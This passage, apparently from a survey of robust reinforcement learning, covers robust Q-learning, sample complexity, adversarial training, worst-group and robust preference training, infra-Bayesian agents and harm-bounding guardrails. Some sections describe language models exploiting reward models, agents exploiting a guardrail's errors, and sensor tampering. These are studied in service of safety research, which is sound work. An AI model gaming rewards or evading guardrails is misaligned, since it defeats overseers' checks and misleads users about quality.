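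The direct approach is to estimate the nominal model from observed frequencies, put a ball around the estimate and run robust value iteration. With 10,000 states and ten actions, however, the model has a billion transition probabilities. Q-learning avoids storing them. It keeps one number Q(s, a) for each state and action, 100,000 in this case, and adjusts it after each observed move from s to s′:

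$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\bigr],$$

where α is a small step size. The bracket is noisy, but its average is exactly the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so the noise cancels over many updates.

### Why one sample is not enough

The robust Bellman equation needs the worst-case average over a ball of distributions, and a single observed next state gives very little information about it. If the learner treats that state as the whole nominal distribution, a relative entropy ball around it contains no other distribution. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the robust update then reduces to the ordinary one.

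Action A's worst-case value was 1 over a relative entropy ball with a radius of 0.009 nats around p = 0.95. A learner who computes the worst case from one trial at a time gets 4.5 on average, and one who uses two trials at a time gets 3.8. For divergence and Wasserstein balls, the average error is always optimistic because the worst-case value is a convex function of the nominal distribution, so its average over random estimates is at least its value at the true distribution.

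Contamination sets avoid this bias. In a contamination set, Nature replaces a fixed fraction ρ of the nominal distribution with any other distribution, so the worst case is (1 − ρ) times the nominal average plus ρ times the lowest value of any state. Because this is linear in the nominal distribution, a single sample is enough for an unbiased estimate.

For relative entropy balls with a small radius, *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) proves that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/n when each update uses n samples. To reach an accuracy of ε, a learner can therefore use about 1/ε samples per update, but it then in effect re-estimates the transition probabilities at every update.

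### Three ways to remove the bias

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, remove the bias by randomising the number of samples. Let b<sub>n</sub> be the average worst-case value computed from 2<sup>n</sup> samples, so b₀ is the ordinary one-sample average and b<sub>n</sub> approaches the true worst case as n grows. The learner picks a level n with probability p<sub>n</sub> = g(1 − g)<sup>n</sup> and draws 2<sup>n+1</sup> samples. It computes the worst case from all of them, then subtracts the average of the worst cases from the odd-numbered and even-numbered halves. This difference, Δ<sub>n</sub>, has mean b<sub>n+1</sub> − b<sub>n</sub>. The learner adds Δ<sub>n</sub>/p<sub>n</sub> to the value of the first sample, and the average result is

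$$b_0+\sum_{n\ge0}p_n\,\frac{b_{n+1}-b_n}{p_n}=\lim_{n\to\infty}b_n.$$

An update takes 2g/(2g − 1) samples on average, which is finite only if g is above ½. An earlier version of the method used a smaller g, so its average was infinite. If g is ¾ or more, dividing by the tiny probabilities of high levels can make the variance infinite. With g = 0.6, an update takes six samples on average, but about one update in 3,800 takes at least 1,024, all from the same state and action. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) caps the level, which brings back a small bias that shrinks as the cap rises.

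Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, need only one sample per state-action pair in each update. They replace the worst case over a small relative entropy ball of radius ρ with

$$\text{mean}-\sqrt{2\rho}\times\text{standard deviation}.$$

For action A this gives 1.28 instead of the exact 1.00. The standard deviation is non-linear in the transition probabilities, but it depends only on the average value of the next state and the average squared value, and a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of each. The learner tracks the two averages with large steps and updates Q with much smaller ones, so the averages can settle before Q changes much. The sampling error then shrinks like 1/√n, the same rate as in ordinary learning.

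Their proof requires γ(1 + √(2ρ)) to be below 1, which limits the radius to about 0.006 nats at γ = 0.9 and 0.00005 at γ = 0.99. Wang and Zhang report that the results hold for much larger radii in many problems. The approximation adds an error that more data can't remove. At γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.005, this error is at most 4.5 per cent of the spread in the approximate Q values.

For total variation balls, Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, alter the observed data instead. With a radius of 0.1, the learner can simulate the worst case by redirecting the best tenth of its observed transitions to the worst state and then applying the ordinary update. It ranks the transitions using values from an earlier stage of training. This works on a single continuous run of experience, without a simulator that can be set to any state.

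### How many samples robustness needs

Sample complexity is the number of samples a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a simulator can produce transitions from any state and action. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, ordinary learning with discount factor γ needs 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per state-action pair, or a million when γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

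Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that robustness can lower or raise this number, depending on the shape of the set. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, restate the bounds. A total variation ball of radius ρ needs

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

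samples per pair, and no method can do substantially better. For a χ² ball, the requirement is never below that of ordinary learning and can be far above it. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, give the best bounds for relative entropy, which also depend on the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. At γ = 0.99, the formulas give:

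| Ball | Radius | Samples relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | About a twentieth |
| Pearson χ² | 1 | About 100 times |
| Relative entropy, smallest probability 0.01 | 0.1 | Between about 11 and 64 times |

The previous best upper bound for the relative entropy example was about 10,000 times the ordinary requirement.

Total variation helps because Nature can always send a fraction ρ of the probability to the worst state. A good state is never much better than a bad one, since the process may soon end up in the bad one. If D is the largest gap between the values of two states, then D ≤ 1 + γ(1 − ρ)D. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, the gap is at most about 4.8, compared with 100 in an ordinary problem, so sampling errors in the transition probabilities matter less.

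This advantage depends on measuring accuracy in absolute terms. If the tolerance were a fixed fraction of that largest gap, the same formulas would give a sample count for the robust learner about 20 times the ordinary learner's, rather than a twentieth of it. The saving comes from extreme caution, so it is a poor reason to choose a total variation ball.

A χ² ball makes learning harder because it magnifies the probabilities of rare events. With a radius of 1, Nature can raise the probability of an event from 0.0001 to about 0.01, but it can't raise a probability of zero. The learner must therefore estimate very small probabilities accurately. By contrast, a total variation ball lets Nature raise the probability of any event by the same amount, ρ, up to a maximum probability of 1.

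When a relative entropy ball has a very large radius, the learner only has to find out which transitions are possible, because Nature can make any of them certain. If the smallest positive transition probability is 0.01, a radius of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, gives Nature this power, and the learner needs about 100 samples per state-action pair at any ε.

Learning from one continuous run takes more samples than learning from a simulator. Jiao and Li's bound for total variation is higher than the simulator bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and Q-learning has the same extra factor in ordinary problems. The bound also grows when the run rarely visits some states or when its starting point influences it for a long time.

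### When the learner never sees the dangerous states

A learner without a resettable simulator has to explore, and Lu, Zhong and colleagues prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) that exploration can fail completely. In their example, each episode lasts three steps and starts in a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step. In the training environment, the process always stays there. The uncertainty set also allows it to move, with probability ρ, to a bad state, where one of two actions is more likely to lead back.

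The learner never visits the bad state in training, so it never finds out which action is better there. If the two actions lead back with nominal probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 and ρ is 0.1, the wrong choice lowers the worst-case value by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A learner that guesses loses 0.025 per episode on average, however many episodes it has seen. The problem remains if the bad state is reachable in training but very rare. If the chance of reaching it is 2<sup>−30</sup> per episode, the learner would need about a billion episodes to see it once.

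A simulator that can start in the bad state solves this problem. For learners without one, Lu and colleagues assume that the worst state has a value of zero, as when a failed robot earns no further reward. The worst model in a total variation ball then sends probability ρ to failure, whose value the learner already knows, and reshapes the rest. The worst-case value equals 1 − ρ times the worst-case value over models that raise no nominal probability by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1.25 at ρ = 0.2. Under this limit, transitions with zero nominal probability stay at zero, so the learner can observe every transition that still matters. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. The total shortfall over K episodes then grows only like √K, so the average shortfall tends to zero.

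Adding an imaginary failure state to an ordinary problem changes nothing, because the process never enters it. In a robust problem, however, the added state gives Nature an option that is worse for the agent, so the environment must really have such a state. In Lu and colleagues' inventory example, the process enters an emergency state of this kind when unmet orders pass a threshold.

Relative entropy and χ² balls leave out unseen states. That makes learning possible, but the policy has no protection if the real environment reaches those states.

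Several agents learning together face a further obstacle, because the number of combinations of their actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million combinations. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves a lower bound by treating each combination as a separate option to test. The bound holds even when Nature cannot reach new states. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, avoid this growth by letting each agent treat the others' behaviour as part of its environment. In their online version, the agents can practise in the altered environments as well as the nominal one.

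### Large state spaces

When there are too many states for a table, the learner represents values by a function with fewer parameters, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network. After each Bellman update, it fits the function to the updated values. Errors can grow at this step because the Bellman update shrinks the largest error, while fitting minimises the average squared error over the states in the data. The two steps together may not reduce either measure of error.

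Robustness makes this worse, because the data come from the nominal model while the worst-case model may lead to other states. One known guarantee requires that no model in the set raises a transition probability by a factor of 1/γ or more, which is only about 1.01 when γ = 0.99. Li and colleagues note that without this condition the values can diverge even when they are approximated by weighted sums of features. Minimising the error in the robust Bellman equation directly is also hard, because that objective isn't convex.

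Their remedy is to build the set from mixtures of a few simulators, as in the shop with three models of demand. The learner needs samples from each simulator but doesn't have to store the transition probabilities. It finds a nearly optimal policy with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and function approximation error.

Another approach is to learn the dual multipliers. Once the multiplier for a total variation ball is fixed, the dual depends on the nominal model only through an ordinary average, so observed transitions give an unbiased estimate of it. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) fit a function that gives the multiplier for every state-action pair, instead of solving a separate inner problem for each one.

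The number of episodes their method needs depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, not on the number of states. This dimension roughly measures how often the learner's value estimates can fit all past data and still be badly wrong about the next situation. They also assume that no model in the set allows transitions the nominal model rules out. The guarantee covers how much data the method needs but not how much computing time, and finding the most optimistic value function that fits the data can be a hard optimisation problem when the function is a neural network.

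*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) extends the method to several agents. In a test with total variation uncertainty, the extended version withstood changes in the transition probabilities much better than its non-robust counterpart and came close to an exact method that stores a full table.

### Trained adversaries

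Most engineers who train neural networks for robotics or games do not solve the inner problem. One substitute, which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues popularised in 2017, is to train a second network, the adversary, to disturb the first, for instance by pushing a simulated robot's legs. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy and improving the adversary.

If the adversary misses the worst disturbance, the policy's score makes it look safer than it is. Training can increase this error, because the policy learns to exploit that adversary's weaknesses.

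Ellsberg's urn shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy bets on black, and the adversary responds by removing all the black balls. The policy switches to yellow, which now wins with probability 2/3. The adversary then replaces the yellow balls with black ones, and the cycle repeats. If training stops just after the policy has switched, its measured chance of winning is 2/3, although the true worst case for either bet is 0. A population of adversaries can prevent the cycle by keeping both urns. A policy judged by the lower of its scores on the two urns would toss a coin between the bets, which guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning. This method works only if the population includes the dangerous cases.

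Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that alternating training can become unstable even in linear-quadratic control, where a Riccati equation gives the exact answer. Theoretical guarantees exist for some versions but tend to be weak. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) study an adversary that can react to the policy, like a driver who blocks a car trying to merge. The disturbance that most reduces the reward may differ from the one most likely to break a safety limit, so they subtract a large penalty for violations from the reward and let the adversary attack the combined objective. The average shortfall in reward and the average violation both tend to zero over many episodes, but the bound on the shortfall grows exponentially with the length of an episode. The bound also assumes that the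 learner's estimates of its model's error are reliable.

If each agent in a team prepares for its own worst case, the agents may prepare for different models, and their actions may not fit together. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) instead trained all the agents against the model that is worst for the team, in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*. They used contamination and total variation sets, whose worst cases have simple formulas, so they did not need a trained adversary. On simulated heating and cooling of buildings and on a StarCraft game, their agents did better than non-robust versions and a recent robust method when conditions differed from those in training. Such results hold for the shifts tested, and a shift outside the uncertainty set can still cause failure.

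Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark by Shangding Gu and colleagues, contains more than 60 tasks with disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and the environment. The standard and robust algorithms they tested all had significant weaknesses.

### Randomised simulators

Domain randomisation is simpler than training an adversary. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws quantities such as friction and mass at random, and the learner maximises its average score. This is the Bayesian approach with one prior over models, so the learned policy can differ from the worst-case policy.

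Suppose the simulator in the earlier machine example draws the chances of wear and breakage uniformly from their ranges. Always running the machine is then worth about 0.6 more on average than servicing it when worn, so domain randomisation would lead to always running it, whereas the maxmin rule led to servicing.

The average also depends on the ranges the engineer sets. Widening the range for breakage makes servicing look better, even if nobody has learned anything new about the machine. Some engineers train only on the lowest-scoring episodes, such as the worst tenth, as a compromise between the average and the worst case. Using a very small fraction leaves few episodes to learn from and can still miss a rare combination of settings.

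Randomisation has an advantage when hidden quantities, such as friction, stay fixed throughout an episode. A network with memory can then infer the friction from the robot's first few movements and adapt. Adapting this way is useless in a worst-case model where friction can change at every step.

### Worst-group training

In supervised learning, a model can have high average accuracy and still fail on a small part of the population. If the training data come from known groups and the set of priors contains every mixture of those groups, the worst case is the group with the highest average loss. A common algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and trains on the weighted loss.

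A relative entropy ball around the whole data set doesn't achieve the same thing. Weihua Hu and colleagues showed in 2018 that, when the loss counts mistakes, robust training over a divergence ball generally picks the same classifier as ordinary training. The worst-case distribution shifts probability from correctly classified examples to mistakes, so the worst-case error depends only on the radius and the ordinary error rate. A classifier that is wrong 5 per cent of the time keeps its advantage over one that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, until the ball is large enough to give both a worst-case error of 100 per cent. The set needs more structure, such as group labels, to change which classifier is chosen.

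Even with group labels, robust training may change little. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested it in 2020 on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men made up less than 1 per cent of the training data. They also varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely:

| Training objective | Regularisation | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
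|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Worst-group loss | Standard | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Average loss | Strong | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Worst-group loss | Strong | 93.5 | 86.7 |

With standard regularisation, the network fitted almost every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the group weights had little effect. Strong regularisation left some training loss in the difficult group, and the worst-group objective could then reduce it.

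Simpler methods are often as good as worst-group training. Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found in 2022 that discarding examples until all groups were the same size gave competitive worst-group accuracy. When the test data come from a group absent from training, the advantage of robust training may disappear. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many methods for this problem in 2020, including worst-group training, and none beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

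### Robust preference training for language models

Developers often train language models on human comparisons between pairs of answers. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the model before DPO training. The people who made the comparisons may have different preferences than the people who later use the model.

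Zaiyan Xu and colleagues (2025) put relative entropy and Wasserstein balls around the comparison data and train on the worst case within each ball. Both versions did better than standard DPO when the preferences at test time differed from those in training. The relative entropy version weights each comparison in proportion to e<sup>loss/τ</sup>, where τ sets how cautious the training is. At τ = 1, a comparison with a loss of 2.3 counts about nine times as much as one with a loss of 0.1.

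A comparison may have a high loss because it reflects a neglected preference or because someone clicked the wrong answer, and a developer can't tell which from the loss alone. Junkang Wu and colleagues' 2024 method for noisy comparisons gives high-loss comparisons less weight rather than more.

If developers know which group each comparison comes from, they can use worst-group training instead. Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues did this in 2024 with survey answers from several countries and improved results for the groups where the model had performed worst. A small group can still have a high loss because its members disagree with one another, and giving that group more weight won't resolve the disagreement.

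Other developers first train a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to get high scores. The scores can keep rising after the quality of the answers starts to fall, because the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. A cautious developer can train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. The developer is then uncertain about the utility of an answer rather than the probability of an outcome, but the maxmin rule still applies if the unknown state is which reward model is correct.

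Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) tested conservative scoring of this kind, in some cases with 25 per cent noise in the preference labels. When the system picked the best-scoring answer from many samples, conservative scoring almost eliminated the fall in quality and improved the final result by up to 70 per cent. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, because the reward models tend to make the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from separate pre-training runs than when the models differed only in their final training. As with a trained adversary, the lowest score in the ensemble can be well above the true worst case.

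The lowest score also depends on an arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores. Comparisons only constrain the difference between two answers' scores, so a model fits the data equally well if a constant is added to all its scores. Suppose one model scores answers X and Y at 5 and 4, and another scores them at 0 and 1. The lowest scores are 0 for X and 1 for Y, so the developer picks Y. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores changes the lowest scores to 5 for X and 4 for Y, so the developer picks X.

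Developers can remove the arbitrary constant by measuring every score relative to a reference answer to the same question. A new answer then beats the reference only if every reward model prefers it. In this example the models disagree, so developers would keep whichever answer served as the reference.

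## Learning agents that keep a set of world models

The robust learners in the previous section start from a nominal model, such as a simulator, and protect against errors in it. An agent acting in the open world has no such model. The standard Bayesian approach is to list hypotheses about the whole environment, give each a prior weight, and update the weights after every observation. Guarantees for this approach usually assume realisability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses.

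Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.85, but the agent considers only 0.95 and 0.5. As data accumulate, its posterior concentrates on 0.95, which is closer to the truth in relative entropy (0.07 nats against 0.27). The agent becomes certain that A is worth 4.5 and keeps choosing it, although A is worth −6.5 and action B is worth 1. It therefore loses 7.5 per round forever compared with choosing B.

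Adding 0.85 to the list would fix this example, but an agent can't list every possible world if the world is more complex than the agent. The world also contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to play well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, so if both players use such a strategy, each may face an opponent they have ruled out.

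Agnostic learning drops the assumption and requires the learner only to do about as well as the best policy in a given class. This works for some prediction problems, but in reinforcement learning it usually takes an impractical amount of data.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy introduced in 2020, lets an agent use hypotheses that describe only part of its environment. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which they wrote as Diffractor and Vanessa, gives the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. The remaining bits may come from a process too complex for the agent to model, but the agent can still represent the hypothesis as the convex set of all distributions in which every other bit is 0, and apply the maxmin rule to that set.

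An agent can also have several such hypotheses C₁, C₂, … with prior weights w₁, w₂, …, and value a policy at

$$\sum_i w_i\min_{P\in C_i}\mathbb{E}_P[u].$$

It averages across hypotheses and takes the worst case within each. If every set contains a single distribution, this is ordinary Bayesian expected utility.

Updating each distribution by Bayes' rule can make the agent abandon its original plan, as in the earlier examples of dynamic inconsistency. Appel and Kosoy illustrate their solution with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The set contains both environments. Saying "tails" after tails is clearly right, which leaves two plans:

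| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The better plan is always to say "tails". If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule gives no reason to favour either environment, because heads has probability one half in both. Saying "heads" then earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for both answers, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

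The infra-Bayesian update keeps, for each environment, the unnormalised probability of what happened and an offset equal to the expected reward from the branch that did not happen. Here the probability is 0.5 in both environments. The offset is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. These values match the table, so the agent still prefers "tails".

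In general, let m be a measure over histories, b its offset and L the observed event. The update is

$$(m,\,b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(m\,\mathbf 1_L,\;\;b+\mathbb{E}_m[u\,\mathbf 1_{\text{not }L}]\bigr).$$

The agent then shifts and rescales all the pairs together, so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change how it ranks its options. But unlike a Bayesian's posterior, the updated beliefs depend on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done if the coin had landed tails.

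Worst-case reasoning can also handle an environment that predicts the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds 1, and an opaque box holds 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Appel and Kosoy include one environment for each possible prediction and assign an unlimited reward to any action that contradicts it. The worst case is therefore always the environment with the correct prediction, so taking only the opaque box is worth 10 and taking both is worth 1.

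Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Appel and Kosoy now recommend as an introduction, connects the theory to robust MDPs. An agent can merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones and allow any transition that the coarse description leaves open. A policy's worst-case value over those transitions is then a lower bound on its value in the detailed world.

### Regret bounds

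Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies what such an agent can learn in a bandit problem, where it repeatedly chooses an action, called an arm, and sees an outcome. Each hypothesis h assigns a set of outcome distributions h(x) to each arm x. One hypothesis h\* is true, but the agent doesn't know which. In every round, Nature can pick any distribution in h\*(x), and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent's regret after T rounds is

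$$R_T=T\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Bigr].$$

The benchmark is an agent that knows h\* but not Nature's choices. This is weaker than the usual benchmark for adversarial problems, which is the best fixed action in hindsight.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a roughly constant number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split. Kosoy's algorithm has regret of order √T over T days in this example, up to logarithmic factors, so its average regret per day tends to zero.

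The proof still assumes a weaker form of realisability, in which one of the hypotheses must contain everything Nature does. The hypotheses must also have a linear structure. The bound gets worse when the set of outcomes satisfying a hypothesis's equations barely touches the set of possible outcomes, because a small error in the equations can then greatly change the worst case.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to general sets of hypotheses. Its forecasting method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts contradict it. Another bettor profits if the forecasts overestimate rewards. The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then profit forever, so large errors of either kind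 must become rare.

For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, a newer algorithm has a proven regret bound of order H√(S³AT). The previous best bound grew like T<sup>2/3</sup>. If both bounds use the same reward scale and we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes with ten states and five actions. The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

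Kosoy and Pathak found a case where a polynomial-time learner achieves regret of order √T. The set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that link the arm to the expected outcome. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that summarises the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less. It plays the highest-scoring arm until the average outcome is too far from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only like log T. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of order T<sup>2/3</sup>, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to √T.

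The problem becomes NP-hard with small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) or letting the arms fill a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even for a planner who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard.

### A first implementation

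In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for problems without states. The learner stores only the extreme points of each set, and its update never creates new ones. When given a single distribution, the learner behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

In their main test, one of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The agent starts out not knowing which arm is which or whether the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent puts ordinary probabilities on the first question and takes the worst case over the second. The Bayesian agents give the risky world a prior probability. The table shows the median regret, with Bayesian agents that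 always choose the arm with the highest expected reward:

| True chance of a risky world | Bayesian's prior chance | Bayesian regret | Infra-Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The rows for mostly risky worlds cover only runs in which the world was risky. In those runs, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret, which means the misinformed Bayesian agent typically pulled it more than 60 times in 100 rounds, while the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once. In safe worlds, however, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm almost every time. The comparison also favours the infra-Bayesian agent because the misinformed Bayesian agent's prior is wrong by a factor of 99.

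### The pessimistic agent

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses complete world models and ordinary Bayesian updating. But to act, it selects models from most to least probable under the posterior until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models.

For example, suppose the posterior probabilities are 0.90 for p = 0.95, 0.07 for p = 0.85 and 0.03 for p = 0.5. With β = 0.8, the agent keeps only the first model and chooses action A. With β = 0.95, it also keeps the second, so A's value falls to −6.5 and the agent chooses B.

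A pessimistic agent explores little, so the agent can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a person. To decide when to do so, it draws a world model and a mentor model at random from its posterior and computes the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It asks the mentor to act when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or when that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking tends to zero.

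Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. Nobody has to describe E to the agent. If μ is the true environment and w(μ) its prior weight, then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The proof uses a world μ<sub>E</sub> that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, the two worlds make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays at its initial value, c<sub>E</sub>. The true model's weight is unlikely to fall far below its prior weight. If β is high enough, the agent therefore probably keeps μ<sub>E</sub> in its set until E happens. While μ<sub>E</sub> is in the set, any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or asks the mentor.

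The required β can be very close to 1. If w(μ) is 0.001 and c<sub>E</sub> is 0.01, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Having the mentor make all the decisions for an initial period can lower the required β by raising the weight of the true model. The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the models and that E is simple enough for the class to include μ<sub>E</sub>. It does not cover a second occurrence of E, or a mentor who causes E. The performance results are only asymptotic, and for a broad class of models nobody knows a practical way to compute the policy.

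### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use similar mathematics for a guardrail that vetoes another system's actions. Each theory about the world gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail blocks the action if a sufficiently plausible theory puts that probability above a threshold. Suppose there are three theories:

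| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Share of posterior among theories at least as probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Averaging over the theories gives a 2.6 per cent chance of harm. The cautious rule keeps every theory whose share in the last column is at least α and takes the highest probability of harm among them. This maximum is 2 per cent when α is 0.1 and 40 per cent when α is 0.04. Bengio and colleagues prove that it is at least the true probability of harm, at all times and for all actions, with probability at least about 1 − α/w, where w is the true theory's prior weight. With prior weights of 1/3 each, the bound holds with probability at least about 70 per cent for α = 0.1 and 88 per cent for α = 0.04.

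A second rule applies when observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then picks the theory with the highest product, here theory 3. With enough data, the probability of harm under the chosen theory is at least as high as the true probability, but the result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

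Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a bandit with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. The agent had 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and up to 25 moves. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also lost most of the reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the hypotheses. A 95 per cent guarantee would need α below about 0.00005, because each hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,024.

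The guardrail may also help against sensor tampering. A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when sensors record harm fit the data equally well until the recording fails. A small enough α probably keeps both theories in the set until then. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

### Learning to notice ambiguity

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to respond to ambiguity instead of programming a worst-case rule. They build on meta-learning, in which a network with memory is trained on many tasks until it can adapt to new ones. Ordinary meta-learning produces an approximately Bayes-optimal agent, which treats unfamiliar situations as if the odds were known.

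Grau-Moya and colleagues add an ensemble of agents that tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in new ones. The network learns from experience what to do when they disagree. In tests based on classic decision experiments, the trained agents became sensitive to ambiguity. As an agent learns more about a situation, the ensemble's members come to agree and the agent goes back to maximising its expected payoff.

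This approach avoids an explicit search for the worst case, but it has no guarantee. If all members of an ensemble make the same mistake, disagreement between them won't reveal it, as also happens with ensembles of reward models. An agent that learned caution in its training tasks may also not be cautious about a new kind of danger.

### Too hard to compute, or too timid to act

Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is intractable and present it as an ideal to approximate. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to find the cautious theories. A network that missed one of these theories would make a dangerous action look safe. An agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit such mistakes, much as a policy can exploit a weak trained adversary. Kosoy and Pathak's learner has proven bounds on running time and regret, but only for a narrow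 class of problems.

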